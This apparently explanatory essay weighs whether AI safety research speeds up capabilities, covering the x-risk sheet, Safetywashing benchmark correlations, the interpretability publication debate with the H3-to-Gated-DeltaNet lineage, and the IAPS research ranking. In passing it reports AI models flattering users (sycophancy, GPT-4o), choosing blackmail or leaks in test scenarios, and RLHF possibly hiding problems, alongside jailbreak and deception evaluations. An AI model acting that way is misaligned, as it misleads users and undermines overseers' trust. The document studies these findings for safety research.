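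An alignment tax is the extra expense of aligning a system, plus any performance lost. It is negative if alignment makes the system perform better. An essay by AE Studio argues that commercial pressure towards more capable AI is practically impossible to resist, so the best safety method is one that companies would adopt even if they cared only about profit. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anthropic reported in 2022 that this kind of training reduced the abilities of small models but improved those of large ones. The essay also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence for rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, though a commenter pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said whether it trained o1 that way.

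Another commenter made the more serious objection that a method can make AI more useful on average while a dangerous system remains easier to build than a safe one, so a negative tax in this sense is no reason for optimism. AE Studio agreed and said it was interested in methods that would draw developers away from less safe ways of gaining the same capabilities. A third critic argued that RLHF teaches models to avoid behaviour people can recognise as bad, which hides the remaining problems while making AI more profitable. AE Studio replied that RLHF was far from a solution, but that models without it would more readily explain how to make weapons.

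The survey gives this strategy little support, because respondents can think two goals are compatible without thinking the best safety methods serve both. The essay also warns against advancing capabilities before reliable methods of this kind exist, and against passing off capability gains as safety work.

AE Studio has since adapted the argument for different audiences. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, from February 2025, compares alignment to solar and wind power, which people dismissed as expensive luxuries before they became competitive. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares it to the F-16 fighter instead.

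AE Studio goes further in its 2026 research programme than it did in 2024, arguing that only alignment that also makes a model more capable will survive. It expects future models to keep learning after their release, and thinks this continued improvement would strip out any other kind of alignment. To find methods that last, it backs many unpopular ideas that each have a small chance of success, and gives researchers engineers, management and computing power to test them quickly. It also pitches alignment research to the US government as a way to make AI reliable enough for defence.

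This plan relies on a gain in capability to keep the safety feature in place, so the gain is intended rather than an unwanted side effect. It would speed up AI development only if developers would not soon have made the same gain by other means. AE Studio doesn't estimate whether they would have. It introduces the programme by claiming that under 10% of researchers in the field expect current methods to solve alignment before AGI arrives. The figure appears to come from the 2024 survey, in which case respondents were judging methods that are now nearly three years old.

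## A questionnaire researchers fill in about their own projects

AE Studio asked people for their opinion of alignment research in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes an older form, the x-risk (existential risk) sheet, which researchers fill in about a single project of their own. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted anyone who claims to make AI safer to explain how, and to consider whether the same work also makes AI more capable.

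### The items on capabilities

The sheet has 15 items. Items 1 to 8 are about how the work might reduce existential risk and how well its results would hold up. Items 9 to 14 are about capability externalities; the first two need written answers, and the other four are boxes to tick. Item 15 leaves room for explanations.

| Item | Question, shortened | How to read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | The researchers make their case and respond to likely objections. |
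| 10 | How could it hasten general capabilities or existential risk? | They play devil's advocate against their own project. |
| 11 | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | A tick is some evidence against the project, but not decisive. |
| 12 | Does it improve general abilities such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, or help research on them? | A tick weakens the case made in item 9. |
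| 13 | In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | A tick suggests that the skill comes with general intelligence. |
| 14 | Does safety improve along with other capabilities, or as a result of them? | A tick suggests a relatively large externality. |

Item 13 would flag a project that teaches models to solve physics problems, but probably not one that makes them more honest, because clever people aren't reliably honest.

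The questionnaire has no total score or pass mark, and according to its instructions, no single answer settles whether a project reduces existential risk. The questions are mainly about differential progress, and none is about how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the project.

### One project, item by item

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five published papers, two of which they had co-written. One of those two introduces Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with actions labeled as moral or immoral. The paper compares how AI agents behave in the games and proposes an "artificial conscience" that steers the agents away from immoral actions.

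For item 9, they answered that the games overlapped with an existing collection, so the paper gave developers few new games for training more capable agents. For item 10, they acknowledged that a change they made to a popular software library "contributes to general capabilities research". To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, they had made the library generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently.

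Item 12 lists efficiency, so a literal reader would tick it. Hendrycks and Mazeika left it blank, explaining in item 15 that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speedups. These are good reasons to think the effect was small, but item 12 covers effects of any size, so another careful researcher could have ticked it for the same project.

The other boxes also call for judgement. Playing text games was already a standard test of AI agents (item 11), although labelling the immoral moves doesn't help an agent win. The answer to item 13 depends on whether the skill is recognising a wrong action or refraining from it, because education probably helps more with recognising it. For item 14, the conscience is added to an agent rather than gained by making the agent cleverer, but a more capable model would presumably make a better conscience.

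### Judging one's own work

Researchers know things about their projects that an outsider would miss. Few reviewers, for example, would have noticed the change to the software library. But researchers also have an interest in finding that their projects' side effects are small, and the questionnaire lets them decide what counts as small.

Of the five sheets, only the one for Jiminy Cricket describes the paper itself as contributing to general capabilities. On the sheet for a theoretical paper on why AI agents might seek power, the answer to item 10 is "N/A". Hendrycks and Mazeika chose the five as examples of work that reduces risk, so they can't show how often the form would identify a harmful project.

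One critic compared the sheet to the ethics forms that psychology students complete before an experiment. In the critic's experience, most students did what they had already planned and adjusted the form just before the deadline. The critic also pointed to a completed sheet in a paper on AI forecasting, and argued that answers this abstract can make nearly any AI paper look useful for reducing existential risk. The critic expected that widespread use of the sheet would push researchers to make claims about safety when they had nothing to say.

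A colleague of Hendrycks replied that researchers already make such claims to funders in conversation, where they can adapt them to the listener. A written answer to a standard question gives critics a specific claim to dispute. The colleague would have worried if every conference required the sheet, but not if funders required it from people seeking AI safety money.

That defence works only if somebody disputes the answers. A funder could ask two outsiders to complete the same sheet and publish all three versions. Doing this for Jiminy Cricket might well have exposed a disagreement about item 12.

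No funder appears to have made the sheet compulsory, though two efforts rewarded or required something similar. A workshop on machine-learning safety at the 2022 NeurIPS conference set aside $50,000, half its prize money, for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk. The following year, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excludes projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. Item 14 on the sheet is similar, but a tick there is only one piece of evidence, whereas a project that fit the call's description was ineligible. The call also left the judgement to reviewers. In the first year, 11 projects shared $10.9 million, according to the University of Pennsylvania's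 GRASP Laboratory, whose members won two of the awards.

### Does the form rule out useful research?

Some safety problems may be impossible to study without more capable systems, so a researcher who avoids ticking any box will never work on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important and neglected problems don't require advances in capabilities. Plenty of other people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait for the advances and then study the results. They also reject the argument that a well-intentioned team should race ahead of its competitors, because they doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead.

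Another critic argued in an online discussion that safety and capabilities don't separate cleanly in deep learning. For example, a tool that shows what a network is computing also helps developers debug it. In the critic's view, insisting on the separation would leave only approaches too narrow to matter if powerful AI arrives soon. A defender of the separation conceded that the two are hard to tell apart by argument, but said that researchers can do so by measurement.

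The advice to wait is sensible for one researcher choosing a next project, but it is less convincing when the safety method itself requires new capabilities. In the 80,000 Hours collection, Expert 2 defended amplification as part of a complete solution to alignment. Amplification would probably get several ticks on the questionnaire, but if safety researchers wait, perhaps nobody else will develop it in the form that safety requires.

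In item 8, researchers say whether their approach strongly trades off against general capabilities or economic value. A tick there is also a bad sign, because companies under competitive pressure may refuse to use the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked it for adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Because item 12 counts against methods that make a model much more capable, the two items together favour methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged. AE Studio would object that companies have no commercial reason to adopt such methods.

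### Measuring both sides

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers also measure what their method does. They should test its effect on a safety score, such as how well a model flags unusual inputs, and on a general capability score, such as accuracy on ImageNet. The aim is to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have improved it anyway. In a simplified form, this is

extra safety = ΔS − b × ΔC

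where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in the capability score, and b is the number of safety points that usually come with one point of capability. The methods and figures below are invented, with b set at 1.5.

| Method | Safety gain | Capability gain | Extra safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter added to a finished model | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| More training of the usual kind | 15 | 10 | 0 |
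| A new training method | 24 | 10 | 9 |

If a researcher reported only the safety gain, the first two methods would look equally good. The third contributes to differential progress but also has a capability externality, so someone worried about acceleration might still object to it. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers look for methods like the first.

Researchers can improve anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data, without making models much more capable. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

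A questionnaire can reveal effects that measurements miss. The faster software library did not improve any model's abilities, so it would not have changed either score. It did make experiments cheaper, and the researchers reported it only because they were answering item 10.

### The Safetywashing correlations

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger team that examined safety benchmarks. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), uses its title to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The team suspected that many benchmarks made this easy, because a model's safety score would rise whenever the model became more capable.

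They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and exam questions in many subjects. After putting the tests on a common scale, they combined each model's results into one capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's standardised result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. Ren and colleagues set the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results that varies most across the models. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests.

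They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. They flipped some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
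| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
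| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first five benchmarks in the table measure much the same thing as an ordinary capability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks the team examined had high correlations.

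The results for ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI bear on item 13 of the Jiminy Cricket sheet. The more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they behaved no better in the games, and if anything slightly worse. Whether a machine ethics project should have that item ticked seems to depend on whether it is about what models know about morality or how they behave.

Two measures of the same property can also give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation. The difference arises because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and for a model that is right with probability p, that term is p(1 − p). If one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of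 the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better). A company could use these scores to claim that the second model is better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They argue that intuition is a poor guide to that correlation. For example, ANLI, an older test of resistance to misleading text, had a correlation of 81.5%, far from the result for jailbreaks, even though both seem to test the same skill.

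### How far the correlations can be trusted

A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues left out several fields without well-established benchmarks, including interpretability, where researchers still argue about side effects case by case.

The figures also depend on the choice of models. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post about the paper, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations aren't causal and might not hold for later models, but defended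 them as a starting point for finding the problems that greater capability won't solve.

Newer work supports this caution. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of what agents did. Models' scores for recognising both kinds of record had a 71% correlation with their scores on a test of general knowledge. For safe records alone, the correlation was 16%, though it had been 85% for the first nine models tested.

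Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones did worse, with a correlation of −44%. With 40 models the correlation was −16%, though the difference could be due to chance. Models with similar general knowledge often had quite different safety scores depending on which company made them, so a company's choices seem to matter as well as its models' capabilities.

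*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, follows the advice to record capability and safety separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.61 points on capability but only 0.11 on avoiding harm. These comparisons make safetywashing harder, but they don't isolate the effect of any one method because the models in each pair differ in many ways.

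All of these figures depend on the quality of the benchmarks used to produce them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, both technical and in how the benchmarks treat risk.

### Why a correlation doesn't show acceleration

A high correlation in the table mostly shows that work on capabilities raises the safety score, so the table doesn't rank safety topics by how much research on them speeds up AI. For example, larger models do better on TruthfulQA, but a researcher could train a model to stop repeating a few hundred misconceptions without making it any better at mathematics.

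Ren and colleagues draw a different conclusion from high correlations. If a problem shrinks as models improve, they argue, capabilities researchers will solve it anyway, and safety researchers should work on something else. On this argument, working on TruthfulQA mainly wastes effort, which is a good reason for a funder to turn a project down even if it wouldn't speed up capabilities.

A low or negative correlation doesn't rule out acceleration either. WMDP has the most negative figure in the table, and Ren and colleagues consider it a poor tool for safetywashing. But like any benchmark of hazardous capabilities, it could help a developer strengthen those capabilities. Better resistance to jailbreaks might also speed up AI by letting a company sell a model it would otherwise hold back, even if the model's capability score stayed the same.

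Researchers could test whether a safety method improves capabilities by training two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and comparing their scores. Repeating this with several models would show whether the result was a fluke. Even a method that clearly raised scores would not speed up capabilities development if developers ignored it or already had something as good.

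## Whether to publish interpretability research

Ren and colleagues' correlations don't cover interpretability. But researchers have publicly debated how interpretability research affects capabilities, and later events have tested some of their predictions.

In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether findings in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out exactly how a network computes its answers, could advance capabilities faster than alignment. They had discussed this with many people, whose opinions varied widely and seemed hard to combine, so they published five people's statements in full, along with their own rule for deciding case by case.

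### The proposed rule

Hobbhahn and Chan thought the decision to publish should depend mainly on how much a finding helps alignment compared with how much it helps capabilities. They saw strong reasons to publish by default: alignment is probably too hard for a few isolated groups to solve, newcomers can only build on work they can read, and people take more care over work that others will check.

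But they also described three ways interpretability could advance capabilities. An insight could improve a model directly or give someone else an idea for a better one, and a tool could help developers find and fix faults faster. They knew of no examples of the first, but for the second they cited two recent papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. They also worried that developers might train models against published tests for deception, which would then stop working.

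Under one proposed rule, researchers would first show findings with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. Fundamental insights are the riskiest findings because they can change how developers design or train models. Methods for detecting what a network represents carry less risk, and further evidence for a known result carries very little. Under the same rule, researchers who are unsure about a finding would ask someone more senior.

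Publication is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. If several groups make the same discovery, any one of them can publish it without the others' agreement, and nobody can take it back. A researcher can ask a senior colleague for a second opinion, but the five statements show that the advice would depend on which colleague they asked.

Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to account for most of the impact, good or bad. Harmless minor publications are therefore weak evidence that a major one is safe.

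### Soares's case for closing some of the research

Nate Soares gave the fullest argument for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares considered interpretability some of the best research for improving humanity's chances, and guessed in 2023 that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but predicted that if it ever succeeded well enough to matter, it would "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". Soares therefore thought researchers would have to start working in private before that happened.

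Soares wanted a network of researchers from different organisations who would share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares accepted that secrecy hinders research, and thought it much more important to keep research aimed directly at capabilities secret.

Another of the five, who signed as Lucius, thought that aligning a model might require understanding it well enough to write something as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. People who understood networks that well could probably also design far better ones, since developers had found the existing designs largely by guesswork. On this view, interpretability had been harmless only because it had achieved little for either safety or capabilities.

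### The replies

A respondent called Richard would publish almost all interpretability research and thought the field had much bigger things to worry about. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, cared more about which projects people choose than about whether they publish, reasoning that a project that would be harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. Nanda took direct effects on capabilities seriously, including those of the induction-heads work, but thought indirect effects were too hard to track. Nanda also thought newcomers worried far too much.

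Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so one commenter replied that anything that speeds up interpretability is likely to improve the balance. Another drew the opposite conclusion: if most readers of a paper work on capabilities, they will use it for that work. Which effect is larger depends on how useful the finding is to each group, and the commenters already disagreed about that.

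A reader of Soares's post argued that secrecy does more harm than it seems to, because interpretability research partly involves building software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and report problems. The reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly hoped that progress based on understanding would produce models that are easier to understand than those found by trial and error. A sceptic answered that a system built from well-understood parts can still be a mystery as a whole.

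Two commenters came close to testing part of the dispute with a survey asking good machine-learning engineers to list the ten most useful things to read. One put the odds at about 4 to 1 against any article by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, being among the ten most mentioned, or a probability of about 20%. The other expected Olah's work to do better but wanted odds of 2 to 1 before betting on it, which puts their estimate somewhere between a third and a half. They disagreed much less about this question than about whether to publish, so the survey's result would probably not have settled their argument.

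### How H3 copies a pattern

Both sides cited the example of H3, or "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a language-model design that draws on research into induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "The cat sat" and later "The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that these heads play a major role in a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

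The right continuation of the sequence "a 2 c 4 a" is 2. A transformer, the standard design for language models, can find it in two layers using attention, which carries information from earlier tokens (words or other small units of text) to later ones. The first layer attaches to each token a record of the one before it, so the 2 becomes "2, preceded by a". In the second layer, attention at the final a picks out the token preceded by a, which is the 2, and copies it.

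Attention is expensive because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models are cheaper, since they read the text in order and keep only a memory of fixed size. But Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, found that existing ones were bad at copying patterns. They designed H3 to do it with this calculation:

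output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

In a simplified unit that handles only the key "a", K and Q are 1 when the current token is "a" and 0 otherwise, and V is the number at the current position. The shift moves each K one position later, and the memory adds up its inputs.

| Step | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: is this token an a? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shift(K): was the previous token an a? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
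| shift(K) × V: what enters the memory | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contents of the memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q × memory: the output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The unit detects the "a", stores the number after it, and outputs that number when the "a" appears again. A real layer runs many such units at once, with settings learned in training. Doubling the length of the text only slightly more than doubles the layer's computation.

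Fu and colleagues tested the design on two copying tasks, then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
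| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Learning to copy patterns seems to have helped a lot, because without any attention layers, H3's perplexity was 3 points lower than the older design's. But when each design kept two ordinary attention layers, the gap shrank to 0.2, and both beat the transformer. The attention layers could presumably do the copying that the older design couldn't. This matters because nearly all the successful later models are hybrids of this kind, where the idea taken from interpretability made the least difference.

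In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) went further and removed attention completely. A larger set of small tests based on interpretability research helped them choose Hyena's features. At 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text about as well as a transformer while using roughly 20% less training computation. At the smaller size they tested, the saving was under 1%, though that Hyena model had more parameters than the transformer.

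The tests may have been more valuable than the design. Poli and colleagues were surprised to find that designs ranked in the same order on the small tests as on real text. If that holds at larger sizes, a developer can reject bad designs without training a large model to test each one. A commenter on Soares's post recalled from a conversation with Oliver Habryka that trial and error becomes more expensive as models do, so developers may look to interpretability for ideas. Habryka also expressed doubts about interpretability in Cotra's survey.

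### What became of the designs

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post written after Hobbhahn and Chan's, predicts that the two papers probably won't bring powerful AI much closer and that designs of this type are unlikely to become the state of the art. Even so, the papers led its author to take the risks of publishing more seriously. Chan replied that concern over H3 had helped prompt the 2023 post, but that such work had not produced any real advance in capabilities, let alone one that lasted as models grew. Chan thought the history of AI gave reason to doubt designs with extra structure built in, because simpler methods usually overtake them once they have more computing power.

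Neither H3 nor Hyena became a standard design, but their successors did much better. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) combined H3's design with a standard part of the transformer. Using an induction task, among others, they worked out that earlier state space models lacked a way to retain or ignore information depending on the content of each token. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

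The next steps changed how the memory works. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) gives the rules for Mamba-2 and for Gated DeltaNet, which its creators presented as an improvement on Mamba-2:

Mamba-2: Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vkᵀ

Gated DeltaNet: Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

Here S is the memory, k is a key such as "a", and v is its value. The numbers γ and α set how much of the old memory survives, and β sets how completely a new value replaces an old one. Suppose the text contains "a 2" and later "a 7", and nothing fades (γ and α are 1). Mamba-2 adds the values, so looking up "a" gives 9. If β is 1 and k has length 1, Gated DeltaNet first erases the 2, so looking up "a" gives 7.

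*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an example of a finer-grained Gated DeltaNet, because different parts of its memory can fade at different rates. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses this method (Kimi, 2026). According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 ranked fourth of 580 models on the combined index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, well ahead of every other open model. *Qwen3.5*, an article on another large open model from that year, describes about three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention.

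So the prediction about this type of design was wrong for the best open models, and these designs have lasted at thousands of times the scale of the first experiments. It is hard to say whether the prediction was right for the leading closed models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about how they build them.

It is less clear how much of this is due to interpretability. Linear attention, the other main ancestor of these designs, dates from 2020, two years before the induction-heads paper. The recall task that Fu and colleagues used is also older than that paper. Researchers already wanted a substitute for attention that needed less compute, and would probably have noticed before long that the existing substitutes couldn't copy. Interpretability seems to have helped them find this problem sooner, perhaps by months, although nobody has measured this.

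The gain from the designs themselves is also uncertain. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over the previous model, but that figure combines the new attention method with several other changes, including better data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), another developer's report, isolates one step and finds that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi's version raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. This result measures only the latest refinement, which is several steps removed from induction heads.

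### Did the models become easier to understand?

This example gives little support to the hope that interpretability would steer the field towards more understandable models. Developers adopted these designs to save compute. Attention at least records which earlier tokens the model used, whereas a fixed-size memory blends them together.

Researchers have had to start studying the hybrid models too. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the layers that use less compute help determine what to look for, and the attention layers then retrieve it. This finding helps explain how the models work, and it might also help a developer decide which attention layers to keep.

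Analysis has improved models in other cases too. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits studies of attention with numerous fundamental improvements. It also describes how researchers studied the way transformers keep track of word order and found better methods, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. These examples depend on a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal analysis by people who were simply trying to build better models. A rule against publishing all such analysis would cover much of ordinary machine-learning research.

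The essay was a discussion paper for an August 2025 meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. It urges the field to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models, and to "diversify away from AI safety". In 2023, Nanda said it would be sad if improving models became the high-status thing to do in interpretability.

The same essay acknowledges that interpretability had not yet had a comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knew, neither step had required looking inside the network. This is some evidence against the expectation that interpretability would help alignment more than capabilities, although it is one researcher's assessment and is more than a year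 old.

Participants in the discussion of the H3 case study did give examples of alignment methods that came from interpretability. One was activation addition, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals while it runs. A commenter contrasted this with Anthropic's broader research on transformers and concluded that public work should concentrate on models' values, where any practical use is likely to be for alignment. Chan thought it unfair to judge broad research by whether it had already solved a particular problem, because it aimed to understand models thoroughly. Another participant added that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

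### Publication rules in practice

Hobbhahn and Chan's rule was advice that no journal or funder required anyone to follow. MIRI's policy of secrecy predated it, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report did not involve an interpretability group withholding a discovery. Some groups may have followed the rule without announcing it, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

Research on induction heads has continued in public. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length. Under the 2023 rule, a study of a known mechanism would probably count as low risk. But if the result holds for full-sized models, a developer could use it to train them more efficiently by starting with short texts. Muşat and colleagues used a simplified task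 and a modified transformer, so the result may not hold in practice, but a senior colleague would have found it hard to judge in advance whether it would.

The private network that Soares wanted has practical problems too. Several people suggested confidentiality agreements, some legally binding and others based on honour. One proposed an online archive where authors would choose who could read each paper and readers would legally promise not to use it for capabilities research without permission, but admitted they could not picture it working. Another warned that if the most cautious researchers stopped sharing their work, the fastest progress would come from teams that expect greater capabilities to solve alignment automatically.

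## Ranking research areas without asking about acceleration, 2025 and 2026

Hobbhahn and Chan's rule is for a researcher who already has a finding. Funders choose much earlier which kinds of research to support. To help them, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a ranking of research areas in May 2025. The ranking is based on *Expert Survey*, in which O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists how much each area mattered and whether $10 million would buy real progress, but not whether the research would also speed up AI.

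### How IAPS scored each area

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories, such as interpretability, privacy and hardware security. They invited 515 researchers, mostly people whose papers they had used as examples of the areas, and about 10% took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated the areas in them.

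For each area, they said how strongly they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

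promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The top area, "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", is about predicting which new abilities models will gain as they get larger. It scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. The ten highest scores were as follows, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
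| Emergence and task-specific scaling | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
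| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of the ten as being about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Cotra's panel had judged similar work in 2023. Deep learning theory came near the bottom of the IAPS ranking.

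The scores measure agreement rather than the size of a benefit. A respondent who expected one area to cut the risk by a tenth and another to cut it by half could strongly agree that both would "significantly" reduce it, giving each a 5.

### A few raters per area

The average area received about five ratings. Twenty-nine areas had too few for a score, including every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Another was the evaluation of automated AI research and development, which was the subject of Open Philanthropy's grant to the Algorithmic Research Group and is one of the areas where a question about acceleration matters most.

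The order at the top could easily have been different. Only three people rated the importance of the emergence area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise would have been 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83 and it would have come third. With a 3 instead, it would have come sixth. The scores for weapons, deception and cyber evaluations also aren't independent. Respondents rated whole categories at a time, so the same three or four people probably rated all three areas.

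Those people may also have been rating their own work, because O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who had published papers in each area and encouraged respondents to stick to their own expertise. The form was anonymous, so the team couldn't check for this bias. The same problem would affect answers about acceleration.

The result for detecting hidden capabilities is one of the firmer ones, because sixteen people rated the area and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other. Feature and circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, ranked 60th, but its seven raters disagreed more than those of almost any other area, so their average is a poor summary of their views. The ratings also don't show whether anyone scored the area lower because they worried about its side effects.

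### Capability side effects in the survey

One respondent worried in a written comment that research on emergence would enable advances in dual-use capabilities, which have both good and harmful uses, and that these advances could offset the safety benefits. The respondent wanted future funding to help independent researchers and academic labs work with the most advanced models. That would let more people outside the companies study the problem, but developers could still use the results because academics usually publish them.

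One study that O'Brien and colleagues cite as an example of this area illustrates the worry. It found that small models' scores on certain tasks can predict new abilities in larger ones. A government could use such a prediction to prepare safeguards before a model exists, but a developer could also use it to decide which of several designs to train at full size.

O'Brien and colleagues report the comment but don't list acceleration among the survey's limitations. The importance rating may cover some of this concern, since a respondent who expected an area to cause serious harm shouldn't agree that it would reduce risk. But the rating can miss side effects that come much earlier, because the statement asks people to imagine that researchers have solved the area's problems and that everyone is using the solutions. Soares predicted that interpretability would produce serious capability gains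 before it produced enough safety, and someone who shares that view could still rate interpretability's importance at 5.

The tractability rating, by contrast, covers only the progress that $10 million would buy. An area could have a high promise score even if the next $10 million spent on it would do harm. This could happen if the first partial solution improved capabilities but only a full solution improved safety.

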